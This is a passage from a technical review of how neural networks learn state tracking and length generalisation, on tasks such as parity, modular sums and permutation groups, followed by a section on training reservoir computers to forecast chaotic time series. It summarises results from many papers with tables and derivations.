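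Gradient descent can be used on a smooth version of description length, but the search can fail. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, built such a version for transformers, in which weights take fewer bits to describe if they cluster around a few shared values. On parity, a transformer with hand-set weights took about 870 bits to describe and was 100 per cent accurate on strings longer than those in training. Training from random weights under the same objective gave a network of 2.8 million bits that fitted the training data perfectly but was only 60.4 per cent accurate on longer strings. The exact solution scored far better on the objective, but the optimiser did not find it.

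### Labels at the end or at every step

Adding labels also changes the loss, because networks that agree on the final answer may disagree along the way. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much difference this makes, in more than 200,000 training runs. The main task was to add a sequence of numbers modulo m, which for m = 2 is parity. They compared three kinds of supervision:

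- The network gives only the final sum.
- The network gives the running sum after each symbol.
- The network reads the whole sequence and then writes out all the running sums, as a language model does when it reasons step by step.

For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded on new sequences of the same lengths. The table gives the size of this set for sequences of varied length, up to 10 or 20 symbols. A dash means no run succeeded even with the largest training set available, which had at most 16 million sequences.

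| Network | Supervision | Parity, up to 10 | Parity, up to 20 | Sum modulo 5, up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Final sum only | 21 | 64 | – |
| LSTM | At each symbol | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| LSTM | Written out afterwards | 692 | 13,400 | 68,100 |
| Transformer | Final sum only | 549 | – | – |
| Transformer | At each symbol | 313 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Transformer | Written out afterwards | 198 | 744 | 1,700 |

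The LSTM learned the task from 80 sequences when it had labels at every symbol, whereas no run had learned it without them. As in running parity, the labels split one long problem into many short ones. Writing the sums out after the sequence ended helped the transformer, which can look back at the input and its own earlier answers, but hurt the LSTM, which has to hold the whole sequence in its hidden state.

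With labels at every symbol, the LSTM needed fewer sequences when the sequences were longer. For sums modulo 5, the number fell from 153 for sequences of up to 5 symbols to 47 for sequences of up to 30. Longer sequences contain more labels, so the total number of labels stayed roughly constant, at about 500 to 900. The automaton has 25 combinations of state and symbol, so each combination appeared about 20 to 35 times. More states require more data. For sums modulo 100 and sequences of up to 30 symbols, the LSTM needed 28,500 sequences.

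Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether a network reuses what it learns at one length for other lengths, by comparing the data needed to train one network on all lengths with the total needed to train a separate network for each. For sums modulo 5 written out afterwards, nine transformers, one for each length from 2 to 10, together needed 28 per cent as many examples as a single transformer trained on all those lengths. With either of the other two kinds of supervision, a single LSTM needed far fewer examples than the separate LSTMs combined.

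The networks that shared learning across lengths were also the ones that were accurate on longer sequences. At twice the longest training length, the transformers were close to chance under all three kinds of supervision. LSTMs with labels at every symbol remained perfect at that length for every modulus up to 20 when the training lengths were varied. With only the final label, LSTMs trained on parity sequences of up to 5, 10 or 20 symbols were also perfect at twice the training length, but those trained on up to 30 symbols were near chance.

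Short sequences can partly make up for missing labels. Trained only on final sums, the LSTM learned parity over up to 20 symbols from 13 sequences when the training set contained the shortest ones first, compared with 64 when lengths were mixed. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that short sequences are more valuable for recurrent networks in this setting, but in their results for sums modulo 5 over up to 10 symbols, the LSTM needed 22,700 sequences with the shortest first and only 707 with mixed lengths.

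### Execution traces

For an algorithm that needs unlimited memory, such as long multiplication, the running answer is not enough to describe each step. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) instead trained networks on step-by-step traces of the algorithm. Their network moves a head over an unlimited grid of symbols, much as a Turing machine's finite control moves a head over a tape. At each step, the trace records the symbol the head reads, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves, but not the internal state of the machine that produced the trace.

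When the task is addition, for example, the trace shows every digit that the machine reads and writes, but not the carry, which the network must learn to remember. The grid holds the rest of the memory, so the network only has to imitate a finite automaton, with labels at every step.

Traces provide information that input–output examples lack. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from any number of input–output examples. Papazov and Flammarion proved in 2025 that a learner can do so from traces in the limit of unlimited data. They also proved that no method can learn every such machine from a number of traces that grows only polynomially with its number of states, so success from small datasets is not guaranteed.

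The most ambitious task was to learn a universal interpreter, which reads an encoded Turing machine from the grid and simulates it. The training data were 75 traces of a 15-state interpreter running five programs on inputs of at most five symbols. The model was a linear recurrent network with a 15-dimensional hidden state and 4,335 parameters. At each step, it multiplies its state by the matrix for the current symbol, with no additive term.

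After 500,000 updates, the network simulated all five training programs and five new ones on inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested. In two of the programs, the size of the encoded machine also grew from 5 to 500. The longest run took 15,316,822 steps, and every action was correct. The new programs required no retraining because the network had learned the interpreter's rules, and each program is stored as data on the grid.

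Papazov and colleagues extracted a discrete machine from the trained network and proved that it correctly simulates every binary Turing machine on every nonempty input. The proof extends to the network itself only if we assume that new inputs would not change the extracted machine, and they could check that assumption only on samples.

Training on traces does not guarantee that a network learns the general rule. For binary addition and multiplication, Papazov and colleagues constructed wrong controllers that match every possible trace within the training lengths but stop too early on longer inputs. Twelve of the trained configurations were large enough to represent these controllers, yet ten of them passed the longest tests, which used 5,000-digit numbers for addition and 1,000-digit numbers for multiplication. Gradient descent evidently tended to find the general rule, but Papazov and colleagues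 leave the reason as an open question.

Success also depended on the training schedule. Across nine configurations with different numbers of updates and learning-rate schedules, the linear network passed the longest tests in five for binary addition, five for decimal addition, three for binary multiplication and two for decimal multiplication. An ordinary tanh network and a GRU also passed the binary tests, with one run reported for each network on each task, so the method does not depend on the linear design.

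It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the traces, because the comparison with input–output training uses earlier results for a different architecture, the Neural GPU. That model learned binary addition from about 200,000 examples and handled random 2,000-bit numbers, but failed on some regular patterns, such as long carries. The new network needed only 25 traces, but each trace contains many labels.

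### How the input represents a step

Another way to help a network reuse a step is to make the step easy to recognise in the input. Jung, Jung and colleagues (*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, 2026) studied this in transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly to the whole sequence. These transformers reuse weights across rounds of processing, whereas the usual recurrent network reuses them across symbols. The task was to follow five coloured balls through a series of swaps, with labels only for the final arrangement. Training used 2 to 10 swaps, and the number of rounds always equalled the number of swaps.

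When a single symbol represented each swap and the network received no explicit information about positions, it got the whole arrangement right for 90.6 per cent of sequences with 11 to 19 swaps. Adding a standard encoding of each symbol's position reduced this to 18.0 per cent. When a short sentence described each swap, the network scored 0.3 per cent with the position encoding and did not learn the training task without it. The other three versions all scored 100 per cent on new sequences of the training lengths.

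A larger shared block raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 4.6 to 35.1 per cent, while a 12-layer transformer without shared weights scored zero. On 40 to 80 swaps, even the best networks were near chance. These figures are averages over only three seeds. Repeating the same weights therefore makes a reusable step possible, but training may still find a step that works for only a limited number of rounds.

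### The cost of reliability

Ebrahimi and colleagues count a success if any of 15 runs succeeds, so their figures describe the best case. *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (Thornton, Shey and Su, 2026) reports results for each seed. Its network, FRANK, combines four recurrent modules with a learned memory and a path that bypasses both. Thornton and Shey work for the company that develops FRANK. The task was to compute the running sum modulo 10, with a label at every position and training sequences of 5 to 20 symbols.

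With six of ten seeds, the trained network made no errors on sequences of two million symbols, 100,000 times the longest training sequence. The networks from the other four seeds failed, with accuracies of 84.4 per cent, 67.6 per cent, 20.1 per cent and chance level. Thornton and colleagues found that each of these four consistently applied a wrong rule instead of making random errors. All 50 runs with five other architectures failed, including ten with a GRU. A GRU can stay correct for that long, however, as the one that Papazov and colleagues trained on addition traces made 50 million correct moves in a row.

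Six successes in ten runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 26 to 88 per cent for the true success rate. If the rate is 60 per cent, five runs give about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one exact network. If it is 26 per cent, the same chance requires 15 runs.

Short tests do not reliably show which runs succeeded. At ten times the training length, FRANK and the GRU had almost the same average accuracy, 96.6 and 96.8 per cent. Some networks that scored at least 90 per cent at that length still made errors at 100,000 times the training length, and two of them fell to chance accuracy. One FRANK network dropped to its final accuracy only after about 2,700 symbols, so a test at ten times the training length would have missed the drop.

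Even one very long test may not be enough to show that a network has learned the task. Thornton and colleagues ran each network on ten sequences of two million symbols, and FRANK got 67 of the 100 sequences entirely right. The six successful seeds got all ten of their sequences right, so the other seven correct sequences came from networks that failed on others.

Finding out what makes training more reliable takes even more runs. In an earlier paper, Thornton had credited FRANK's error correction to the connections between its modules. Without those connections, three of ten seeds succeeded, compared with six of ten with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent, an experiment would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

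## State tracking in linear recurrent networks

Theorists have worked out which automata linear recurrent networks can simulate, and have given exact weights for many of them. Experimenters have trained networks of the same design and found that training often fails to reach those weights. The known weights make these failures easier to interpret, because they show that the network can solve the task.

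A linear recurrent network updates its state by the rule

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t-1) + b(x_t)

The current symbol x_t determines the matrix A and the additive term b, and the readout usually has nonlinear layers. The main advantage of this design is speed. Two successive updates combine into a single update of the same form, so a computer can combine updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, processing T symbols in about log T rounds. A tanh network has to process the symbols one at a time. The method takes the least computation when A is diagonal, because each entry of the state then has its own multiplier. Mamba, a widely used state-space model, uses a diagonal A.

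### Groups as test tasks

The usual test tasks come from groups. A group is a set of reversible operations that includes the combination of any two of them. Each input symbol stands for an operation, and after each symbol the network outputs the combined effect of all the operations so far. The automaton for this task has one state for each operation. Since every operation is reversible, no symbol merges two states, and the final state depends on the first symbol as much as on the last.

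Parity is the group with two operations, and counting modulo n is a group with n. The order of the symbols doesn't matter in either, so both groups are Abelian. The smallest group where order matters consists of the six permutations of three objects, as in the short program from the first section that swaps x, y and z. Of the 120 permutations of five objects, half are even, meaning that they consist of an even number of swaps, and these form a group of their own.

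### What linear networks can express

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that linear networks whose matrix A is diagonal or is the same for every symbol compute only functions in TC⁰, the class that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute. This holds even if the number of bits per activation grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Transformers have the same limit. Following permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that most researchers believe to be larger than TC⁰. If they are right, neither kind of network can follow these permutations at every length with a fixed number of layers.

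The limit disappears if A can be any matrix and depends on the input symbol. The designer writes the transition table for each symbol as a matrix of 0s and 1s, and starts the hidden state as a vector with a 1 in the entry for the start state and 0s elsewhere. Each multiplication then moves the 1 to the entry for the next state, so one layer can simulate any finite automaton. But multiplying by full matrices takes a lot of computation.

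Merrill and colleagues also measured how many layers a network needed to exceed 90 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the training length. A simple recurrent network and a linear network with full matrices needed one layer at every length tested. Mamba needed more layers as the sequences of even permutations of five objects got longer. It also needed more layers on another group of 60 operations, although the TC⁰ limit does not rule out a solution for that group. They could not tell whether a solution with fewer layers didn't exist or training had failed to find it.

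Mamba has no solution for parity that works at every input length, because its multipliers lie between 0 and 1, and a diagonal network with non-negative multipliers cannot swap two stored values. Yash Sarrof and colleagues proved in 2024 that such networks cannot compute parity at finite precision. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction that it otherwise leaves unchanged, and the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to all matrices, showing that parity requires at least one negative or complex eigenvalue. If n is not a power of two, counting modulo n requires a product of the network's matrices to have a complex eigenvalue, as a rotation does.

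Replacing each multiplier s with 2s − 1 extends its range to between −1 and 1. The network can then compute parity with a single number h, which stays the same on a 0 and changes to 1 − h on a 1. Grazzi and colleagues trained this signed version of Mamba on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested it on sequences of up to 256. The best of three runs had perfect accuracy, while the best run of the original Mamba was no better than guessing.

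DeltaNet, another linear network, uses a matrix that shrinks the state along one direction. With the extended range, it can also reflect the state along that direction. A suitable reflection swaps two entries, so one layer can follow any sequence of swaps. A permutation of n objects takes at most n − 1 swaps, so *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) lets the network apply several reflections for each symbol.

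The general construction needs three reflections per symbol to track permutations of four objects, but trained networks with only two still worked on sequences much longer than their training length of 128. The 24 permutations correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, and two reflections are enough to make any rotation in three dimensions. Siems and colleagues examined a trained network and found that it used pairs of reflections, with over 95 per cent of the variation in their directions confined to three dimensions.

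Training also did worse than theory allows. Siems and colleagues proved that two layers with one reflection per symbol can follow permutations of three objects, but the networks they trained performed poorly with two layers and needed a third.

### Stacking diagonal layers

Shakerinava and colleagues worked out exactly which groups a stack of diagonal layers can track when the multipliers may be complex numbers. Their theorem covers finite precision and sequences of every length. A stack of k layers can track a group G if and only if there is a chain

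G = G_k ⊵ G_(k−1) ⊵ … ⊵ G_0

in which G_0 contains only the operation that does nothing and every quotient G_(i+1)/G_i is Abelian. In other words, each group in the chain divides the one above it into equal blocks, and the order in which blocks combine makes no difference. Each layer tracks one set of blocks.

One layer can therefore track only Abelian groups. Without the additive term, this is because multiplying by diagonal matrices in a different order gives the same result. The additive term can make the order matter, but then the stored number can grow without limit. Suppose that swapping x and y changes a stored number from h to −h, and that swapping y and z changes it to 1 − h. Doing the first swap and then the second gives h + 1, while the opposite order gives h − 1. Performing this pair of swaps three times restores the original arrangement but changes the stored number by 3. On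 a long enough sequence, the number becomes too large to represent at any finite precision.

The proof shows that every other attempt also fails. An entry whose multiplier has size less than 1 loses information about past inputs, and one whose multiplier has size greater than 1 overflows. The remaining entries rotate about a centre. Two rotations about different centres can combine into a shift, as the two swaps did, and repeated shifts overflow. All the rotations of an entry must therefore share one centre, which means their order doesn't matter.

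Two layers are enough for the permutations of three objects because they have a chain of two steps. The even permutations of five objects have no such chain of any length.

The two-layer solution splits each rearrangement of x, y and z into two parts. The first part either swaps the first two positions or leaves them alone. The second moves everything zero, one or two places to the right, with the last position wrapping round to the first. Swapping y and z, for example, is a swap of the first two positions followed by a move of two places. The first layer stores 1 or −1 and changes sign whenever the input rearrangement includes a swap. The second layer stores a point on a circle and turns it by 120° for each place moved, anticlockwise if the first layer's new value is 1 and clockwise if it is −1.

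| Instruction | Places moved | First layer | Second layer | x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 0° | 0, 1, 2 |
| Swap x and y | 0 | −1 | 0° | 1, 0, 2 |
| Swap y and z | 2 | 1 | 240° | 1, 2, 0 |
| Swap x and y | 0 | −1 | 240° | 2, 1, 0 |

The six combinations of sign and angle correspond to the six arrangements. Swapping the first two instructions makes the second layer turn clockwise first and end at 120°, which stands for 2, 0, 1. Each layer only multiplies its own state by a number, but the second layer's number depends on the first layer, so the stack can keep track of order.

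### Training misses the two-layer solution

Shakerinava and colleagues then trained such networks on sequences that grew from two symbols to 60. One of them, AUSSM (the adaptive unitary state-space model), multiplies each entry by a complex number of size 1, so it can carry out the solution above directly. A simplified version has no additive term. The table gives the longest sequence, up to 1,000 symbols, on which accuracy stayed above 90 per cent, first for one layer and then for two. A dash means the network did not reach 100 symbols.

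| Task | Signed Mamba | AUSSM | Simplified AUSSM | Simple recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 200 | 160 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Counting modulo 6 | – / – | 940 / 100 | 240 / 240 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Counting modulo 60 | – / – | 240 / – | 300 / 260 | – / – |
| Permutations of three objects | – / – | – / – | – / – | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Even permutations of four objects | – / – | – / – | – / – | 1,000 / 1,000 |

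Both two-layer unitary networks failed on the permutations of three objects, although exact weights exist for them, while an ordinary recurrent network reached 1,000 symbols. Each figure is the best of 81 runs, so a dash means that every run failed. (The paper's text describes the two-layer recurrent network as struggling on the even permutations of four objects, but its results table gives 1,000.)

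The results for simpler groups also suggest that training is the problem. A second layer can pass on what the first one computes, so a two-layer network can represent everything a one-layer network can. Yet adding a second layer reduced the length up to which AUSSM tracked parity from 1,000 symbols to 200. The problem also affects nonlinear networks, since the ordinary recurrent network failed to count modulo 60.

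The extra layer helped in at least one case. Two-layer signed Mamba reached 360 symbols on a group of eight operations that combines parity with counting modulo 4. A single layer failed to reach 100 symbols, consistent with the theory's prediction for one layer with real multipliers.

### Errors that never shrink

Chung and colleagues offer an explanation based on what happens to small errors. Take a sequence of symbols that returns every state of the automaton to itself, such as two 1s in parity. Over this sequence, the updates of a linear layer combine into a single map F(h) = Ah + b. If the hidden states c and c′ stand for two states of the automaton, exact tracking requires F(c) = c and F(c′) = c′. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

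A(c − c′) = c − c′

The matrix therefore preserves the difference between the two states. It also preserves any error in that direction, so a hidden state that starts slightly too close to the wrong answer is still just as close after the sequence.

When the state is a single number, the graph of a linear network's update F is a straight line, and if it has two fixed points it must be the line F(h) = h, which leaves every value unchanged. A curve can have several fixed points and be nearly flat at two of them, so that nearby values move closer to them, as in the tanh neuron that stores one bit. This flatness corrects small errors, but it also makes gradients vanish, which makes training harder.

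When layers are stacked, the second layer's matrix depends on the first layer's state, so the joint update is not linear. The argument still applies to each layer separately over any sequence that returns the layers below it to their starting states.

The theorem still allows a linear network to succeed. Multiplying by −1 is exact in floating-point arithmetic, so a signed network whose multiplier has rounded to −1 makes no error at that step. Chung and colleagues add that parity is a forgiving test. An error changes sign with every 1 but does not grow, and the two states are far apart.

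If each return to the starting state adds an average error d in a consistent direction, and the closest two states are a distance M apart, the errors reach the midpoint after about

T ≈ M/(2d)

returns. Counting modulo n on a circle shows how quickly this becomes a problem. The n positions are 360/n degrees apart, so the network can tolerate an error of 180/n degrees. With a consistent error of 0.1° per symbol, counting modulo 3 lasts for 600 symbols and counting modulo 60 for only 30. Conversely, an error of just under 1° per symbol leaves every answer modulo 3 correct up to length 60, so sequences of that length give training little reason to remove it.

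To test the account, Chung and colleagues added a small random error to the hidden state at step 20 in networks trained on permutations of three objects. In a tanh network, the error had shrunk to about five millionths of its original size by step 1,000. In one linear network, it had grown by a factor of 400 billion by step 500, but the answers were still readable because the distances between states had also grown. At its best setting, the tanh network reached 1,000 symbols with all three seeds. Versions with several other nonlinear functions, such as the rectified linear unit, also reached 1,000 symbols in the best of three runs, but versions with two functions that only rescale the whole state failed.

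They also measured the typical spread of hidden states that represent the same arrangement and divided it by the distance between the closest two arrangements. The step at which this ratio passed one half correlated strongly with the length at which accuracy failed (0.87 on logarithmic scales, over 107 runs). This is weaker evidence for the formula than it may seem, because any readout has trouble telling overlapping groups of states apart, so the two lengths would probably be related whatever caused the spread. Nobody has checked the formula directly, because the error d cannot be recovered from a trained network.

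### Passing a test without an exact solution

Chung and colleagues also found that a one-layer signed Mamba tracked permutations of three objects for 100 symbols, with all three seeds of its best setting. This appears to conflict with the fact that no single diagonal layer can track this group.

The theorem rules out a network that tracks the arrangement correctly at every length, but the pair of swaps on which the single layer failed shows how a network can still succeed on shorter sequences. With suitable updates for the other four permutations, one entry of the state holds a whole number, and another holds 1 after an even number of swaps and −1 after an odd number. That sign and the remainder when the whole number is divided by 3 determine the arrangement. On random sequences the whole number goes up and down instead of growing steadily, and its typical size after n symbols is about √(2n/3).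 That is about 6 after 60 symbols, 8 after 100 and 26 after 1,000. A readout that has learned the right answer for every whole number that occurred in training will still be right most of the time at length 100, but not at 1,000.

The trained network may well use a different code. An added error shrank by about 1 per cent per step in this network, so it was also slowly losing information about its past. This loss also rules out tracking over arbitrarily long sequences, but it does little harm over 100 symbols.

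The same design did not reach 100 symbols in the experiments of Shakerinava and colleagues. Chung and colleagues tested no lengths between the training range and 100, so a small difference in the longest sequence the design could handle might explain both results. Linear networks in the later study sometimes went much further. One with full matrices and a multiplier that depends on the symbol reached 1,000 symbols in its best run with two layers, but averaged 467 over three seeds.

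### Deleting the additive term

If linear networks cannot correct errors, the source of those errors matters. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, traces them to the additive term b in single-layer networks that apply reflections as DeltaProduct does. Deleting b changes what training finds, but a solution still exists because the reflections alone can represent every task in the study.

Howe trained networks on sequences of 32 symbols, each standing for one of two operations, to report the position of one chosen object. The table shows the median accuracy over five seeds at the 512th symbol. At the 32nd symbol, the median was 100 per cent in every row, both with and without the term.

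| Task | Reflections per symbol | With b | Trained without b | b deleted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting modulo 3 | 2 | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| Permutations of four objects | 3 | 26% | 100% | 99% |
| Even permutations of five objects | 4 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations of five objects | 4 | 20% | 100% | 99% |

At the 512th symbol, networks with the additive term were close to chance on every task, while networks without it were right on every task except counting modulo 3. The last column shows what happened when Howe set the term to zero in networks that had trained with it, with no further training. On the four tasks other than counting, 18 of the 20 networks then worked at the 512th symbol, so training had found the right reflections but the additive term had hidden their effect.

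All 49 networks that had fitted the training sequences still fitted them without the term, contrary to Howe's prediction that the networks relied on it to do so.

The additive term may grow because it lets the state get longer, which raises the scores for correct answers, and the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as those scores rise. Reflections never change the state's length, so they cannot raise the scores this way. Howe presents this explanation as an interpretation. Larger readout weights would also raise the scores, so it remains unclear why the additive term grows.

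Deleting the additive term does not always help. When Howe gave the parity networks more reflections than they needed, removing the term after training fixed only one or two in five. The simplified AUSSM has no additive term, yet it still failed on permutations of three objects and did worse than the full version on parity with one layer. Howe does not explain why training fails on counting modulo 3 but succeeds on the even permutations of five objects. Counting modulo 3 may fail because two reflections can make a rotation of any angle and the task needs exactly 120°, but the even permutations also require exact rotations.

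A network without the additive term is still linear, so Chung and colleagues' theorem still applies. The errors at each step were small enough for 100 per cent accuracy at 512 symbols, but this result doesn't show that the network could correct them.

Another way to avoid small errors is to round the transitions. *FLASH PD-SSM* (Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses matrices with a single 1 in each column, much like an automaton's transition table, combined with a diagonal matrix. The network selects one of these matrices for each symbol. The selection has no useful slope, so training uses the slope of a smooth approximation instead. After training on up to 40 symbols with a label only at the end, the network averaged 96.3 per cent on sequences of 40 to 256 symbols, over four regular tasks and five seeds. A gated version of DeltaProduct averaged 80.7 per cent and Mamba-2, a later version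 of Mamba, 58.9 per cent. Rounding is only a partial solution. An earlier network of the same type reached only 100 symbols on permutations of three objects in Chung and colleagues' tests, and its diagonal matrix and additive term can still introduce errors.

### Starting near a solution

Would training stay at an exact solution if it began there? The two studies that tried this got opposite results.

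Shakerinava and colleagues initialized AUSSM close to the two-layer solution for permutations of three objects. When it started close enough, training succeeded, and the network worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. They give no success rate. Howe's paper wrongly cites their work as showing that training fails even near a solution.

Howe built networks that solved parity and permutations of five objects exactly, with the additive term set to zero but free to change during training. Training made the term grow, and accuracy at the 512th symbol fell from 100 per cent to 50 per cent for parity and 23 per cent for permutations. Networks that started from the same solutions but had no additive term stayed at 100 per cent.

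The experiments differ in their networks, tasks and test lengths, so they do not contradict each other. Training can improve a network that starts in a region around the solution, as in AUSSM, while in another design, moving in one direction keeps lowering the loss but causes errors on long sequences. Howe's comparison isolates that direction because the two versions differ only in the additive term. Random next symbols, which helped pull Abudy and colleagues' networks away from exact solutions, are not a factor here.

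### States never visited in training

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose that networks fail on long sequences because training covers only some of the states those sequences produce. They trained existing Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps, starting sequences from states the models can reach. The models could then handle sequences of 32,000 symbols. This evidence comes from language modelling, not group tasks.

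The whole-number code for permutations of three objects fits the hypothesis well, since the readout fails on numbers absent from training. An exact solution for a finite group avoids this problem, because its hidden state takes only a few values and short sequences reach all of them. Howe therefore argues that unvisited states cannot explain why training moves away from an exact solution. This holds at the start of training, but once the additive term has grown, long sequences can again produce states that did not occur in training, so the hypothesis may still explain why the readout fails on them.

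The explanations are therefore compatible for networks that have learned the task at the training lengths. Training leaves a small error at each step, and the additive term is one source of it. A linear update cannot remove this error, so after enough symbols the hidden state is either closer to a wrong answer or in a region the readout was not trained on. Training on more states could make the readout work over a wider range, but it could not restore information that the state has already lost.

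None of this explains why two-layer AUSSM failed in Chung and colleagues' experiments. It failed to track permutations of three objects even at the sequence lengths used in training, so it never had a working solution that errors could degrade. It succeeded when training started from weights near a solution, which suggests that, for this network, the difficulty is reaching the solution from a random start.

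## Training reservoirs and recurrent networks on time series

Training a reservoir computer changes only the readout, and a formula gives the best one, so training can't get stuck at a worse readout. Researchers mostly use reservoirs to forecast time series. For that task, the formula guarantees the best fit to the next value but not a good forecast further ahead.

### One best readout

To train a reservoir, run it on the training series and store its hidden states as the columns of a matrix R. Store the targets, which in forecasting are the next values of the series, as the columns of a matrix X. Ridge regression then finds the readout matrix W that minimises

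‖X − WR‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. This function is convex, and with λ above zero it curves upwards in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum. Setting its slope to zero gives the formula used by Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*:

W = X Rᵀ (R Rᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Rᵀ is R with rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix. For a single neuron and a single target, the formula reduces to the sum of each state times its target, divided by the sum of the squared states plus λ.

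Without the penalty, there can be many equally good readouts. If two neurons always had the same activation, for example, only the sum of their weights would matter. The penalty also limits how much the readout magnifies small disturbances. In *Error Bounds and Periodic-Point Approximation in Autonomous Echo State Networks*, Abbajee, Anderson and colleagues (2026) left out the penalty and fitted noise-free data from one system to within about two parts in a billion. But their readout could magnify a change in the hidden state 22,000 times, so a disturbance of one millionth could shift the prediction by about 0.02.

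The formula doesn't determine the reservoir. Zhang and Cornelius tuned five settings of their reservoir, including the scale of the recurrent weights, with a separate search that isn't guaranteed to find the best values.

### How much a reservoir can remember

Herbert Jaeger proposed a way to measure how much of its past input a reservoir keeps. His method feeds the reservoir independent random numbers and, for each delay, trains a readout to reproduce the input from that many steps ago. The capacity at that delay is the squared correlation between the readout's output and that earlier input, so it is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for none.

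Jaeger proved that the capacities at all delays add up to at most the number of neurons. This follows from the dimension count in the section on approximation, because N neurons can't reproduce more than N uncorrelated signals. *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* reports that random sparse reservoirs reach about 60 per cent of this limit.

In 2012, Dambre and colleagues extended the limit to nonlinear functions of past inputs, which count toward the same total. Suppose the inputs are random signs, +1 or −1, and the parity of a subset of inputs is the product of its signs. The last ten inputs have 1,023 non-empty subsets, whose parities are all uncorrelated. A reservoir of 100 neurons has a total capacity of at most 100, so on average it captures less than 10 per cent of the variation in each parity.

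Two settings largely determine how a reservoir divides its capacity. One is the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the recurrence matrix. In a linear neuron with a recurrent weight of 0.9, 12 per cent of an input remains after 20 steps, compared with 82 per cent for a weight of 0.99. A larger spectral radius usually means a longer memory, but above 1 the reservoir may lose the echo state property. *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* recommends a value of about 0.9. This is only a rule of thumb. Abbajee and colleagues note that a spectral radius below 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for the echo state property in general.

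The other setting is the scale of the input weights. A tanh neuron is almost linear for small inputs, turning 0.1 and 0.2 into 0.100 and 0.197. It turns 2 and 3 into 0.964 and 0.995, so larger input weights produce more nonlinear features but make the original values harder to recover.

### Running on its own predictions

To forecast more than one step ahead, the reservoir takes its own prediction as the next input. With the recurrence matrix U and input matrix V from the first section, the hidden state then follows

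h_(t+1) = f((U + VW) h_t + b)

As with the output feedback described earlier, the trained readout is now part of the recurrence. A reservoir that forgets its starting state when it receives real data may behave quite differently when it runs on its own predictions, and it must behave differently to imitate a chaotic system.

The regression is convex only because the input at every training step comes from the true series. Minimising the error ten steps ahead would put W inside the nonlinear function f repeatedly, and a single minimum would no longer be guaranteed. Training therefore minimises the error one step ahead, even when the user wants a long forecast.

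Abbajee and colleagues derived two bounds on how the error then grows. The global bound assumes that the true system stretches every error by the largest factor found anywhere in the region, which gives the same sum as in the approximation theorems. The local bound uses only the largest factor between the true and predicted states at each step. They tested both bounds on three chaotic systems: the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces x with 3.91x(1 − x), the two-variable Hénon map, and the Lorenz equations sampled about ten times per time unit.

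They built 50 random reservoirs for each system and trained them on only 50, 100 and 300 steps respectively. The table shows how many steps each bound stayed below the width of the whole region, and the step at which the median forecast error reached 10 per cent of that width. Every column except the last is for the reservoir with the longest forecast.

| System | Neurons | Global bound | Local bound | Forecast | Forecast, median of 50 (range) |
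|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map | 30 | 12 | 27 | 32 | 29 (19–32) |
| Hénon map | 50 | 16 | 29 | 55 | 52 (50–55) |
| Lorenz equations | 100 | 8 | 26 | 115 | 93.5 (42–115) |

The proven bounds held in all of about 3.5 million checks, as expected. They are of limited use for an unknown system, because calculating them requires its true equations.

A better fit lengthens the forecast only slightly, because errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. In the logistic map they grow by a factor of about 1.63 per step on average, so making the one-step prediction ten times more accurate adds fewer than five steps to the forecast.

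A chaotic system also contains unstable periodic orbits, paths that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. Abbajee and colleagues searched for these in one reservoir per system, again the one with the longest forecast. For the logistic and Hénon maps, the reservoir reproduced every periodic point with a period of up to four (13 points for the logistic map and 8 for the Hénon map) and had no false ones in the region the data covered. For the Lorenz equations, it had orbits within 0.0008 of the shortest true one, in a region 84 units wide.

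This is good evidence that one-step training can capture more than the next step, but the study doesn't prove that a reservoir must have an orbit near each true one. The Lorenz reservoir also shrank disturbances far too little in the most stable direction. One trip around the true orbit shrinks a disturbance in that direction to about a ten-billionth of its size, but the reservoir shrank it only to about a fiftieth. Of the 105 solutions the search found across the three systems, 44 left the region of the data, and most of those lay far outside it.

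### Which magnet will the pendulum stop at?

Zhang and Cornelius chose a system that is hard to predict even though it isn't chaotic in the long run. An iron bob swings above three magnets until friction brings it to rest at one of them. The starting states that lead to a given magnet form its basin of attraction, and the three basins are intricately interwoven.

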